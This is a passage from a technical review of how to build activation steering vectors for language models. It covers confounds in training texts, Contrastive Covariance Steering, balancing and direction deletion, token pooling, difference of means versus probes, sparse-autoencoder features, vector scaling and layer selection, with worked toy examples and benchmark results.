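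The vector for each concept was the average activation on its texts minus the mean of the averages for all classes of text in the data. A language model rated the steered output from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

The vectors scored 0.565 with the natural mix and 0.306 with the skewed topics, a fall of 46%. The cosine similarity between the skewed vectors and the topic direction was 0.849, so about 72% (0.849²) of a skewed vector's squared length lay along the topic direction. The remaining 28% included everything else in the vector, including the concept it was meant to encode.

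To see how much of the loss was due to the topic, the researchers used the topic labels to find the topic direction and removed it from the skewed vectors. The score rose to 0.583, slightly above the score for the natural mix, so the skewed vectors still contained the information about the concept, and the topic had interfered with its effect. But in practice, researchers often have no topic labels and may not know that the topics are skewed.

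### Contrastive Covariance Steering

Xenos and colleagues propose Contrastive Covariance Steering, a remedy that doesn't require anyone to name the confound. It uses texts for several other concepts to find the directions that vary for reasons unrelated to the target. The method has four steps.

The first step is to center the activations. Let μ_c be the average activation for class c, where a class is the set of texts for one concept. The grand mean μ_G is the average of all the class averages. The researcher subtracts it from every activation. For the target class, the displacement

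δ = μ_target − μ_G

is the uncorrected steering vector.

The second step is to build the contrast matrix. For each class, the researcher computes a scatter matrix S_c, the average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ over the activations h in that class. For any direction w of length one, wᵀS_c w is the average squared distance of the class from the grand mean, measured along w. The contrast matrix is

A = S_target − r × (average of S_c over the other classes)

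A direction scores high in A if, along that direction, the target texts lie far from the grand mean and the other texts don't. The number r sets how strongly the method penalizes variation in the other classes.

The third step is to keep the k directions at right angles to one another that have the highest total score. These are the k leading eigenvectors of A, which standard software computes without any training. The fourth step is to project the displacement onto them. If W is the matrix with these directions as its columns, the steering vector is

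v = WWᵀδ

The projection keeps the part of δ that lies within the chosen directions and discards the rest.

The toy vector (3, 2, 0) shows the effect. Suppose the cheerful texts have a variance of 1 around their own average on both the cheerfulness and food axes. The displacement adds 3² = 9 to their scatter for cheerfulness and 2² = 4 for food. It also adds a cross term of 3 × 2 = 6, because the same texts are high on both axes. The other classes vary little in cheerfulness but a lot in how much they mention food.

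| | Cheerfulness | Food | Cross term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target class | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Other classes, on average | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Contrast matrix with r = 1 | 9 | −15 | 6 |

The projection shrinks the confound but doesn't remove it entirely. With k = 1, the best direction is about (0.97, 0.23, 0), and projecting (3, 2, 0) onto it gives (3.3, 0.8, 0). The cosine similarity with pure cheerfulness rises from 0.83 to 0.97, or to above 0.99 with r = 3.

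On the planted topic, the method scored 0.543 under skew, 88% of its score with the natural mix. The uncorrected vectors scored 0.306, and the vectors from which the researchers had deleted the topic direction scored 0.583, so the method recovered about 86% of the gap. Its vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.071 with the topic direction.

The method works here because texts for other concepts also vary in topic, so the topic direction is heavily penalized. It would not remove a confound that appears only in the target texts. For example, if one model wrote the target texts and another wrote all the rest, the target texts would lie far out along the direction that separates the two models' writing, while the other classes would vary little along it. The contrast matrix would give this direction a high score, and the projection would keep it.

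Xenos and colleagues then compared the method with six other steering methods in three models and four domains: AxBench, the Big Five personality traits, emotions, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model gives true answers. The method did best in all 12 combinations of model and domain. On AxBench, it beat the strongest alternative by 48–70% and the ordinary difference of means by 75–151%. On emotions, it beat the strongest alternative by 13–27%.

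The scores for Gemma 2 9B, one of the models, are typical. AxBench scores range from 0 to 2, and the others from 0 to 100.

| Gemma 2 9B | AxBench | Personality | Emotion | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 | 79.5 |
| Difference of means | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 | 84.8 |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 92.2 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 | 71.9 |

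In all three models, telling the model to include the concept worked better on AxBench than any steering method. Contrastive Covariance Steering worked better than the instruction in the other three domains.

Both parts of the method contributed to the AxBench results. Adding the projection raised the score by 0.28–0.36 for an ordinary difference of means and by 0.17–0.19 for vectors already centered on the grand mean. Most of the benefit came from the first five to ten other concepts. The score was 0.811 with 10 and 0.814 with 20, then declined with 50.

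The researchers tuned k and r separately for each concept. With k = 32 and r = 1 throughout, the method still beat the six alternatives in 10 of the 12 combinations. But it needs enough examples per concept to estimate the scatter matrices.

Keeping only a few directions also removes noise, so these benchmark gains don't prove that confounds were the problem in the original vectors. The result with the planted topic is more direct evidence, but it covers only ten concepts and one kind of confound.

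### Matching and balancing the texts

A researcher can also prevent confounds when collecting the texts, either by matching the two texts of each pair, as Zeng and colleagues do with their templates, or by balancing the two sets.

Balancing matches the two sides as whole sets. The texts may vary in topic or length, but both sides have the same mix, so p₊ = p₋ and the confound cancels in the average. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, used balancing on a large scale, following the design of an earlier study by Sofroniew and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories for every combination of 100 topics and 171 emotions, for a total of 205,200. Hollowell recorded the activations of another model, Gemma 2 27B, on these stories. Each emotion's vector was the average activation for that emotion minus the average over all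 emotions. Topic cancels in this subtraction because every emotion has the same 100 topics.

The stories also had to convey the emotion without naming it, to keep the vector from encoding the emotion's name. Hollowell read 300 of them and found that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion and none named it.

Balancing requires a label for each confound and texts on both sides for every combination of labels. Ten topics, three lengths and two formats already give 60 combinations. A property that nobody thought to label can still differ between the sides. For example, sad stories might have longer sentences than joyful ones on every topic.

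### Deleting a known direction

If the researcher knows the direction of the confound, simple arithmetic removes it from the finished vector. For a confound direction u of length one,

v′ = v − (uᵀv)u

In the toy model, u is the food axis (0, 1, 0) and uᵀv is 2, so v changes from (3, 2, 0) to (3, 0, 0). Xenos and colleagues used this formula to delete the planted topic.

One way to find u is to make a second set of pairs that differ only in the confound and compute their difference of means. For instance, long and short versions of neutral texts would give a length direction. The second set needs the same care as the first, because removing u from the steering vector will also remove any other difference between the second set's two sides.

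Another way is to remove the directions along which neutral text varies. Sofroniew and colleagues did this after finding that their raw emotion vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion. They recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They then removed enough of these directions from every emotion vector to cover 50% of the variation in neutral text. Hollowell repeated the procedure with 500 neutral dialogues, and it removed 18% of the variance of the raw vectors, even though the texts used to build those vectors had perfectly balanced topics.

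Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, tested the effect of this cleanup in two small Qwen2.5 models. They made vectors for eight emotions from labeled comments, then measured the probability that a text with a given emotion scores higher along that emotion's vector than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the smaller model, the average over all layers and emotions rose from 0.616 to 0.883 after the cleanup.

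The researchers also combined the eight vectors into one for positive versus negative emotion and compared it with a sentiment vector made from labeled tweets. Deleting directions found in neutral text raised the cosine similarity between the two from 0.076 to 0.717. At the layers they used for steering, a single direction explained over 99% of the variation in neutral text, so deleting that direction accounted for almost all of the increase.

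Cleaning the vector also improved steering. When the smaller model classified tweets, the raw vector shifted the model's preference between "positive" and "negative" by 0.11 at the highest strength, less than the 0.19 from the best of 50 random directions. The cleaned vector shifted it by 0.39.

The cleanup did not help classifiers trained to predict sentiment from the eight emotion scores. On tweets, their accuracy was 88.7% with raw vectors and 88.0% with cleaned ones. A trained classifier can learn to discount a component that all the scores share, but steering with a raw vector adds that component to every token.

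### When the confound overlaps with the target

Deletion is safe in the toy model because the directions for food and cheerfulness are at right angles. The directions for real properties often overlap, and Khan and colleagues warn that removing what varies in neutral text may also discard information about sentiment.

The loss depends on the cosine similarity ρ between the two directions. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) derives, for features in a small network, that deleting one direction leaves the other with 1 − ρ² of its squared length. That is 64% at ρ = 0.6 and 19% at ρ = 0.9. Nothing remains if the two directions are exactly parallel or opposite. In 30 small networks that represented two features in opposite directions, deleting one feature's direction raised the error in reconstructing the other from 0.020 to 0.046.

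Deletion can make a steering vector worse, because it removes part of the target along with the confound when their directions overlap. Suppose the target is (3, 0, 0) and the confound direction is u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), so that ρ = 0.6. A confound of length 2 adds (1.2, 1.6, 0), and the resulting vector, (4.2, 1.6, 0), has a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the target. Deleting u leaves (1.92, −1.44, 0) and lowers the similarity to 0.80. If the confound had length 10, the vector would be (9, 8, 0), with a similarity of 0.75, and deletion would raise the similarity to 0.80.

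An oblique projection can remove the confound by moving activations along u, as ordinary deletion does, but by an amount that leaves the target unchanged. However, it stretches some other directions. Samanta and colleagues show that the greatest stretch is at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.25 at ρ = 0.6, 2.3 at ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 at ρ = 0.99. Noise along the stretched directions grows by the same factor.

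The researcher also has to know where the target lies, which is usually what they wanted to learn from the steering vector. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) uses labels instead. In one of the paper's examples, removing gender from the representations of a system that screens job applications can damage its predictions of profession, because some professions are strongly associated with gender. The paper's projection makes gender undetectable to any linear classifier and preserves the linear relationship between the representations and the profession labels. It requires labels for both gender and profession, and a researcher who has them could often balance the texts instead, provided there are enough examples of each combination.

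### Choosing a remedy

The remedies differ mainly in what the researcher must know beforehand.

| Remedy | What the researcher must know or have | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by hand | Which properties to keep the same in each pair | A difference that nobody noticed remains |
| Balancing the sets | A label for each confound | Each new confound multiplies the number of texts |
| Deleting a direction | The confound's direction, or neutral texts that vary along it | Part of the target disappears if the two overlap |
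| Projecting against other classes | Labeled texts for roughly five to ten other concepts | A confound found only in the target texts remains |

A researcher who suspects that a steering vector mixes several differences, but can't name them, can try to split the vector. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026), Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues match each positive activation with the most similar negative one and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This network rewrites each difference as a sum of a few learned directions. The researchers then steer with each direction separately and have a language model describe how the output changes.

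This method revealed directions related to refusing requests inside a vector for unsafe answers, and removing those directions changed the model's behavior in a targeted way. The method doesn't require a list of confounds in advance, but it took 8,192 examples from each dataset. Someone also has to decide which directions belong to the target.

For a property of style, matched rewrites on many topics are the best starting point because they remove even unlabeled confounds. Balancing can then remove known differences that rewriting tends to introduce, such as length. Deletion and projection are more useful for large collections of unpaired text. Both can remove part of the target property, so it's worth comparing text generated with the vector before and after the correction.

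Measuring the angles between vectors is no substitute for that test. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* found that cosine similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in their side effects across several variants. A vector at right angles to a length direction may still make answers longer, because later layers respond to the whole activation and can turn one property into another.

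## From recorded activations to a single direction

The researcher runs the finished texts through the model and records its activations. They then choose which tokens' activations to use, how to compute a direction from those activations, and how to scale the resulting vector.

### Which tokens to read

The difference of means needs one activation per text. If T is the set of tokens that the researcher reads, the usual summary is their average:

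h(x) = (1/|T|) Σ hₜ(x), summed over the tokens t in T

If we read only the last token's activation, T has one member. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025) say in *DISCO* that this is why many researchers read the last token.

The last token's activation also depends heavily on which token it is. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared true and false statements, usually taking activations from the final punctuation mark. When they used the final word instead, the activations sometimes grouped by that word, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false.

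In chat models, the last few tokens of a prompt are formatting tokens, and the choice of which one to read activations from can affect how well the vector steers. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) tested this with vectors for 512 concepts. For moods, steering succeeded about 73% of the time with vectors read at the token that opens a header, and 99% of the time with vectors read at the token that closes one. The best token can differ between layers, and four candidates at each layer of a 32-layer model give 4³² combinations, so the paper uses the model's attention to choose among them.

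For multiple-choice pairs, the natural place to record activations is the answer letter. Averaging over the P tokens before it as well would only divide the vector by P + 1, because both prompts share those tokens and their activations cancel in the subtraction.

When activations are averaged over both the prompt and a free-form answer, the shared prompt cancels only if the two answers have the same length. Suppose a 50-token prompt precedes a positive answer of 50 tokens and a negative answer of 150. The prompt makes up half of the positive average and a quarter of the negative one, so a quarter of the prompt's average activation remains in the difference. Averaging over only the response tokens avoids this, and also leaves out any system prompt that told the model how to behave. Venhoff and colleagues averaged over only the stretches of reasoning that they had labeled with the target behavior.

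In a passage of prose, the property is usually spread over many sentences, and the last token is often a period. Averaging over all tokens keeps what is common to the whole passage but dilutes anything that appears in only a few places. Max pooling, which takes the largest value of each activation dimension across the tokens, preserves brief signals but is sensitive to outliers. One compromise is to average the last 50 or so tokens. Each of these tokens comes after most of the passage, and no single token dominates the average. This gives extra weight to endings, though, so if every eerie passage ends with a revelation, the vector will partly encode revelations.

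In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared the options on short answers and reviews in three models. They measured the probability that a text with the property scores higher along the direction than a text without it. For true and false answers, the last token did better than the mean by 0.007 to 0.016. For positive and negative reviews, the mean did better by 0.006 to 0.015, although none of these differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. Max pooling did worst in all six comparisons, but they had computed the direction from last tokens and applied it to every token, which put max pooling at a disadvantage.

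Two studies of steering also favor averaging for longer texts. *EPSVec* (2026) uses vectors to generate synthetic film reviews. Averaging over all tokens scored 72.3 on a 100-point measure of how closely the generated reviews resemble real ones, while using the last token scored 66.5. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) got better results from averaging when the vectors represent a language, and suggests that punctuation at the end of a text carries little information about the language.

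For a style that runs through whole passages, the most sensible default is to average the activations over the passage, but other methods can work better for other kinds of content. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, and max pooling worked best for social and governance content.

### Three ways to compute the direction

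Let dᵢ be the difference between the two activations in pair i. The difference of means is the average of the dᵢ. The main alternatives are the first principal component of the differences and the weights of a linear classifier.

The first principal component is the direction along which a set of points varies most. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, scale the differences between paired activations to a common length and take their first principal component. In its standard form, without that scaling, the calculation is

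v = the w of length one that maximizes Σ (w·(dᵢ − d̄))²

where d̄ is the average difference. The standard calculation therefore subtracts the difference of means before it looks for a direction. *EasySteer* (2025), a software library for steering, also offers a version that centers each pair on its own midpoint. The two texts then lie at dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2, so this version maximizes Σ (w·dᵢ)² and keeps the average difference in the calculation. A principal component has no sign, so the software reverses it if the positive texts score lower along it than the negative ones.

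A two-dimensional example shows how this can go wrong. The first number represents eeriness and the second represents sentence length.

| | Eeriness | Sentence length |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Pair 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Pair 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Pair 4 | 2 | −1 |
| Average difference | 2 | 0 |

Every positive text is eerier than its partner by the same amount, so the difference of means, (2, 0), is the eeriness direction. Once the average difference is subtracted, only sentence length varies, so the standard principal component is (0, 1). Steering with it would change sentence length but not eeriness. The midpoint version also gives (0, 1), because the squared differences add up to 9 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 20 for sentence length and only 4 × 2² = 16 for eeriness. If the differences in sentence length were half as large, their squares would add up to 5, and the midpoint version would give the eeriness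 direction, but the standard version would still give (0, 1).

A linear classifier, or probe, is trained to tell the two sets apart. Logistic regression, the usual choice, gives each activation a probability of being positive,

p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. The steering vector is then w. A close relative, the linear discriminant, has an explicit formula:

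w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the two sets, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary within each set. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives more weight to directions in which activations vary little, where a small difference between the sets is easy to detect.

Suppose now that the second number is a faint trace of formatting that later layers ignore.

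| | Eeriness | Formatting trace |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the averages | 2 | 0.2 |
| Variance within each set | 4 | 0.0025 |
| Discriminant weight | 0.5 | 80 |

The two sets overlap a great deal in eeriness, since their averages are only one standard deviation apart. The averages are four standard deviations apart along the formatting trace, so the discriminant points almost entirely in that direction. It separates the texts very well, but moving an activation two units along it raises eeriness by only about 0.01, compared with 1.99 for the same move along the difference of means.

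*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found this problem in actual models, using probes fitted by ordinary least squares, which doesn't penalize large weights. In one test setting, a single direction with almost no variance held 91.5% of the probe's weight. In Llama 2 7B, a search through the 100 components with the most weight found no direction with an appreciable causal effect. With ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, the heavily weighted directions did affect the model.

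A classifier's direction can also tilt away from the target feature when another feature overlaps with the target. Marks and Tegmark described this problem for truth directions and tested how it affects steering. They computed directions from statements about cities, then used them to shift activations while the model judged statements about Spanish words. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it normally does true statements, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, logistic regression scored 0.13 for making the model judge false statements as true, and the difference of means scored 0.77, although the two directions classified the statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were almost the same, at 0.55 and 0.58.

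The choice matters less when the two sets are far apart. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) computed both kinds of vector for compassion, and their average cosine similarity in Llama was 0.99. For honesty in Qwen, where the sets overlapped more, it was 0.80. The paper suggests that logistic regression may be preferable in such cases because it optimizes the separation between the sets. That is a good reason to use it for detection, but the experiments on truth show that better separation does not always improve steering.

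Some comparisons of steering vectors are hard to interpret because the vectors were not equally strong. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered LLaMA 7B towards truthful answers. On a combined score for truthful and informative answers, the model scored 42.3% when steered with the difference of means, 34.8% with the classifier weights and 30.5% without steering. They chose the best strength for each direction separately, and at those strengths the difference of means changed the model's predictions on ordinary text more than four times as much as the classifier weights did. Part of its advantage may therefore come from stronger steering.

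Sadeghi and Becker dealt with this by comparing directions at strengths that had the same effect on neutral text. They also tested a whole range of directions between the discriminant and the difference of means:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

With λ near zero, the formula behaves like the discriminant. As λ grows, the covariance matters less and w turns towards the difference of means. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection was. The combinations covered three models and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment.

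For truthfulness, the best detector steered only 21–64% as strongly as the difference of means. For sentiment, a direction between the two steered 27–56% better than the difference of means, but when detection and steering used the same kind of text, this gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. A probe's weights may therefore steer poorly even when the probe scores well.

### Im and Li's comparison

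Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compare these methods in theory and in experiments. They ask which vector v, added to the negative activations, brings them closest to their positive partners, and measure closeness by the average squared distance:

average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²

The derivative with respect to v is 2v minus twice the average difference. It is zero when v equals the average difference, so the difference of means is the best choice by this measure.

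The theorem is correct, but it covers only distances between activations. If the pairs differed in topic as well as the target property, it would still hold, and the best vector would include the topic difference. It also doesn't imply that the vector that minimizes squared distance has the largest effect on the text.

For their experiments, Im and Li took seven behaviors from Anthropic's evaluation datasets and from datasets that Panickssery and colleagues had generated. They used the smallest Llama 2 Chat model and steered at layer 13. A validation set determined the multiplier for each method, from 0.5 to 3. Averaged over the seven behaviors, the model gave the target answer the following probabilities:

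| Method | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 71% | 23% |
| Linear classifier | 56% | 33% |
| First principal component of differences | 53% | 42% |
| First principal component of all activations | 53% | 45% |

The difference of means did best on every behavior in both directions. For corrigibility, it raised the probability to 86%, compared with 79% for the classifier and 64% for the principal component of the differences. A plot of the corrigibility activations showed the same problem as the toy example, with the two sets differing in a direction almost at right angles to the principal component.

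But this test doesn't fully separate direction from length. Im and Li scaled the principal components to length one and the classifier weights to one standard deviation of the activations, and they limited all multipliers to 3 or less. They note that the classifier's vector pointed in a similar direction to the difference of means but was much shorter. The classifier's vector might have done better with larger multipliers.

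The results for open-ended questions are less clear. GPT-4 rated how strongly the answers showed the target behavior, and each method's score was the rating with the vector added minus the rating with it subtracted. The difference of means had the largest effect on four behaviors and the classifier on three. But the classifier led by larger margins, especially for corrigibility, where it shifted the rating by 7.58 points, compared with 2.28 for the difference of means. Over all seven behaviors, the average shift was 1.65 points for the classifier and 1.09 for the difference of means.

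The difference of means also did harm on multiple-choice questions where the model already favored the target answer. It lowered the probability of that answer for all seven behaviors, by 44 percentage points for corrigibility, while the classifier raised it for all seven. Im and Li explain that the vector represents a move from negative to positive activations, so it isn't designed for activations that are already positive.

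### AxBench and sparse-autoencoder features

Steering vectors can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to approximate each activation as a sum of a few features. Each feature has its own direction, and adding that direction should bring out whatever the feature represents. Researchers can train the network on activations from ordinary text without choosing concepts in advance, and they get thousands of ready-made vectors from it.

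In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested these features against simpler methods. They took 500 concepts from automatically generated descriptions of the features for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the model under test wrote 72 ordinary responses to other instructions.

The steering test used answers to ten instructions per concept, generated at 14 strengths. A language model scored the answers on the 0-to-2 scale described earlier. The best strength was chosen on half of the instructions, and the reported score comes from the other half. A separate test measured how well each direction detected the concept in a text, where guessing would score 0.5.

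| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| First principal component of differences | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| First principal component of positive texts | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Linear classifier | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The difference of means scored higher than the features at all four layers and won 58.7% of the direct comparisons. The classifier detected concepts as well as the difference of means but steered less than half as well. Instructing the model to include the concept scored 0.894, much higher than any of these methods. A vector that Wu and colleagues trained jointly for detection and steering scored 0.543.

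The design may have put the difference of means at a disadvantage. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive texts and Gemma the negative ones, so the vector could encode differences between the two models' writing as well as the concept. Wu and colleagues also averaged over all tokens of all texts at once, so a response of 300 tokens counted three times as much as one of 100. They acknowledge a different problem for the features, whose automatic descriptions often name individual words and miss more abstract concepts. A feature with a wrong description will fail the test even if it reliably steers towards something else.

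Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the descriptions were the main problem. They replaced the descriptions with tags, such as "baseball", that users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, had given their own posts. For each pair of feature and tag, they measured whether the feature was active on most posts with the tag and few without it. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that had little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches.

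They also changed the steering, fixing the feature's activity at a chosen value instead of adding the feature's direction. They chose the value separately for each feature, using 20 instructions. With labels from several of the forums, the features scored about as well on AxBench's scale as LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of extra weights and had scored about 0.6 in Gemma 2 9B. The features still did worse than an instruction in the prompt.

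A control test suggests that the choice and labeling of features made most of the difference. When Jørgensen and Hansen used 100 random features with the old descriptions, the scores were close to those of Wu and colleagues, who had also tuned the strength for each concept. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), choosing features by their effect on the output also improved steering in three models. *From Input to Output* (2026) raised scores on AxBench concepts by 23.2% by filtering out features that looked unsuitable for steering, but covered fewer concepts.

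These results don't show that features beat the difference of means on equal terms, because Jørgensen and Hansen used different and often simpler concepts, which also raised the scores for prompting, and did not compute a difference of means for them. The confound-resistant version of the difference of means from Xenos and colleagues also clearly beat the simple version on AxBench. A well-chosen feature can steer well, but the researcher needs a sparse autoencoder for that model and layer with a feature that matches the concept. The difference of means is more practical for a property that someone can demonstrate in pairs but not easily name.

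### The length of the vector

The length of the difference of means varies with the concept, the layer and the model. Many researchers therefore scale the vector to length one, so that they can add equally large vectors for different concepts at the same layer. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) achieves the same by rescaling the vectors for all seven tested behaviors to their average length at that layer.

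Equal lengths are not enough for a comparison between layers, because the activations themselves differ in length. Each layer rescales the residual stream before working on it, so the effect of a push depends largely on its size relative to the activation. A common remedy is to make the push a fixed fraction of the activation's length:

h ← h + α‖h‖v̂

Here v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length one, and α = 0.2 means a push of 20%. Xenos and colleagues use this formula and test values of α from 0 to 1. The example below uses invented lengths for two layers of one model.

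| | Layer 10 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a typical activation | 20 | 120 |
| Length of the difference of means | 4 | 12 |
| Push with the original vector, α = 1 | 20% | 10% |
| Push with a unit vector, α = 4 | 20% | 3% |
| Push with relative scaling, α = 0.2 | 20% | 20% |

With the original vector or the unit vector, steering might seem to work better at layer 10 only because the vector is larger relative to the activations there. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) points out that comparisons between models have the same problem, since activations tend to have larger norms in larger models.

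The fraction can be of each token's activation length, as in the formula, or of an average for the layer. Venhoff and colleagues used an average, scaling each vector to the length of the mean activation. The two options differ most where lengths vary from token to token. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), lengths were fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models but varied much more in Gemma. Length alone carried almost no information about the concepts tested, so little is lost by rescaling activations before comparing them.

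Rescaling a steering vector discards its original length, which is worth recording together with the spread of the activations along the vector. If the two sets of texts produce nearly the same activations at some layer, their difference of means will be short and may be mostly noise. Rescaling makes it as long as a vector from a layer where the sets differ clearly.

Scaling vectors to the same fraction of the activation's length doesn't guarantee that they disturb the model equally either. Sadeghi and Becker based their comparisons on adding a vector 10% as long as the activation in Llama and Qwen, but only 1% as long in Gemma, where activations were far longer. They then adjusted the strength of each direction until all of them changed the model's predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same amount. A comparison of layers can use the same procedure, with several strengths tested at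 each.

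## Choosing the layer

The same pairs yield a different steering vector at every layer, and many of those vectors may have little effect. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for joy, anger and sadness in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a multimodal model with 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. They added each vector at one layer at a time, scaled to 12% of the activation's length, and had a separate classifier score the emotion of the generated text. The vectors had almost no effect at layers 0–5 and 25–27. They worked best at layer 18 for joy, 17 for anger and 20 for sadness.

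### Why depth matters

A steering vector works well at a layer only if the model already represents the property there. Early layers have combined little information from different tokens, so they may not yet represent a property like irony, which depends on a whole passage. If the activations for the two sets of texts differ at such a layer only because the texts use different words, the vector will encode that difference in wording instead of the property.

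The vector must also be added with enough layers remaining to use it in their computations. If it is added after the last layer, it can only make some next words more likely and others less likely.

Wang and colleagues combine the two conditions in one formula. Let r(l) be the accuracy of a probe that reads the property at layer l, and let L be the last layer. Then

effect(l) ∝ max(0, r(l) − θ) × max(0, L − l − τ)

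Here θ is the accuracy the probe must exceed, and τ is the minimum number of remaining layers the model needs. The example below uses invented accuracies, with L = 27, θ = 0.5 and τ = 2.

| Layer | Probe accuracy | Accuracy above θ | Remaining layers above τ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| 25 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The probe does best at layer 25, but steering works only at layer 15.

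The researchers fitted θ and τ separately for three models. The formula predicted the peak layer correctly for Qwen2.5-Omni, but was off by one layer for Phi-4-Multimodal and by nine for MiniCPM-o 4.5. The two close predictions are weak evidence for the formula, because it is easy to match a single peak with two adjustable numbers per model. The formula is more useful as an illustration than as a way to choose a layer. It also counts every remaining layer as helpful, although later layers can undo a change as well as act on it.

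### Reading at one layer and adding at another

A researcher can take the vector from one layer and add it at another. All layers write to the same residual stream, so vectors from different layers have the same number of entries.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies how models correct for steering. The available sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B came from layer 50 of 80. Adding its directions at layer 33 produced better text and clearer corrections than adding them at layer 50, perhaps because more layers remained to process the change. But the researchers chose layer 33 after seeing such results. They also wanted the model to correct itself, so someone who wants the steering to last might choose a different layer.

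The same direction can mean different things at different layers, since each layer changes the contents of the residual stream. Testing every combination of where to compute the vector and where to add it would also take 1,024 comparisons in a 32-layer model, instead of 32. Most researchers therefore compute a separate vector at each layer and add it at that same layer, so they only have to choose one layer.

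### The full sweep

The most direct way to choose a layer is to try them all. Computing the vectors takes little compute, because a single pass through the model yields a text's activations at every layer. Generating and scoring steered text takes much more, and the researcher has to repeat it for each layer at several strengths.

In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) swept 22 layers at five strengths each, or 110 runs per behavior per model. In their open-ended tests, each run answered 32 prompts, for a total of 3,520 answers per sweep. Wang and colleagues generated 16,800 texts in their sweep of Qwen2.5-Omni for three emotions.

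Strong steering often makes the text incoherent, and a model that scores the output can score nonsense as the target behavior, especially if the target is hallucination. Hundia and colleagues therefore had the scoring model rate fluency too. They considered only combinations of layer and strength for which more than 28 of the 32 answers were at least passably fluent.

The best result in a sweep is partly luck. With 50 test questions and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, so scores of 80% and 84% at neighboring layers don't show which layer is better. The best of 110 such comparisons will usually look better than it is, so it needs a final test on new prompts.

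A sweep should also record whether the vector pushes in the intended direction. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, tested four behaviors at three layers in each of three models, with vectors from 20 pairs. For three of the behaviors, the vector made a word typical of the target less likely at two or more of the three layers in at least one model. A vector meant to strengthen refusals cut Qwen2.5 7B's refusal rate from 78% to between 36% and 44%. The best layer was in the middle for sycophancy and somewhat later for sentiment, but varied between models for toxicity and refusal.

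Even for one behavior in one model, the layer chosen by a sweep is only the best on average across questions. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) repeated the sweep separately for each question in 13 multiple-choice datasets. The best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers away from the best overall layer in Llama 2 7B Chat, and 6.5 layers away in Qwen1.5 14B Chat. Steering each question at its own best layer would have increased the effect by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen.

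Those gains are an upper limit, because finding them requires trying every layer on the same question the researcher wants to steer. Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict the best layer from the prompt. Steering at the predicted layer worked better than steering at a fixed one, but training the network requires results from a full sweep of the layers.

### Vector length and the separation index

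Several measures are meant to find good layers without any steering. The simplest is the length of the difference of means, which is supposed to be greatest where the two sets differ most. But length mostly tracks the size of the activations, which tends to grow with depth, so picking the longest vector would favor late layers almost automatically.

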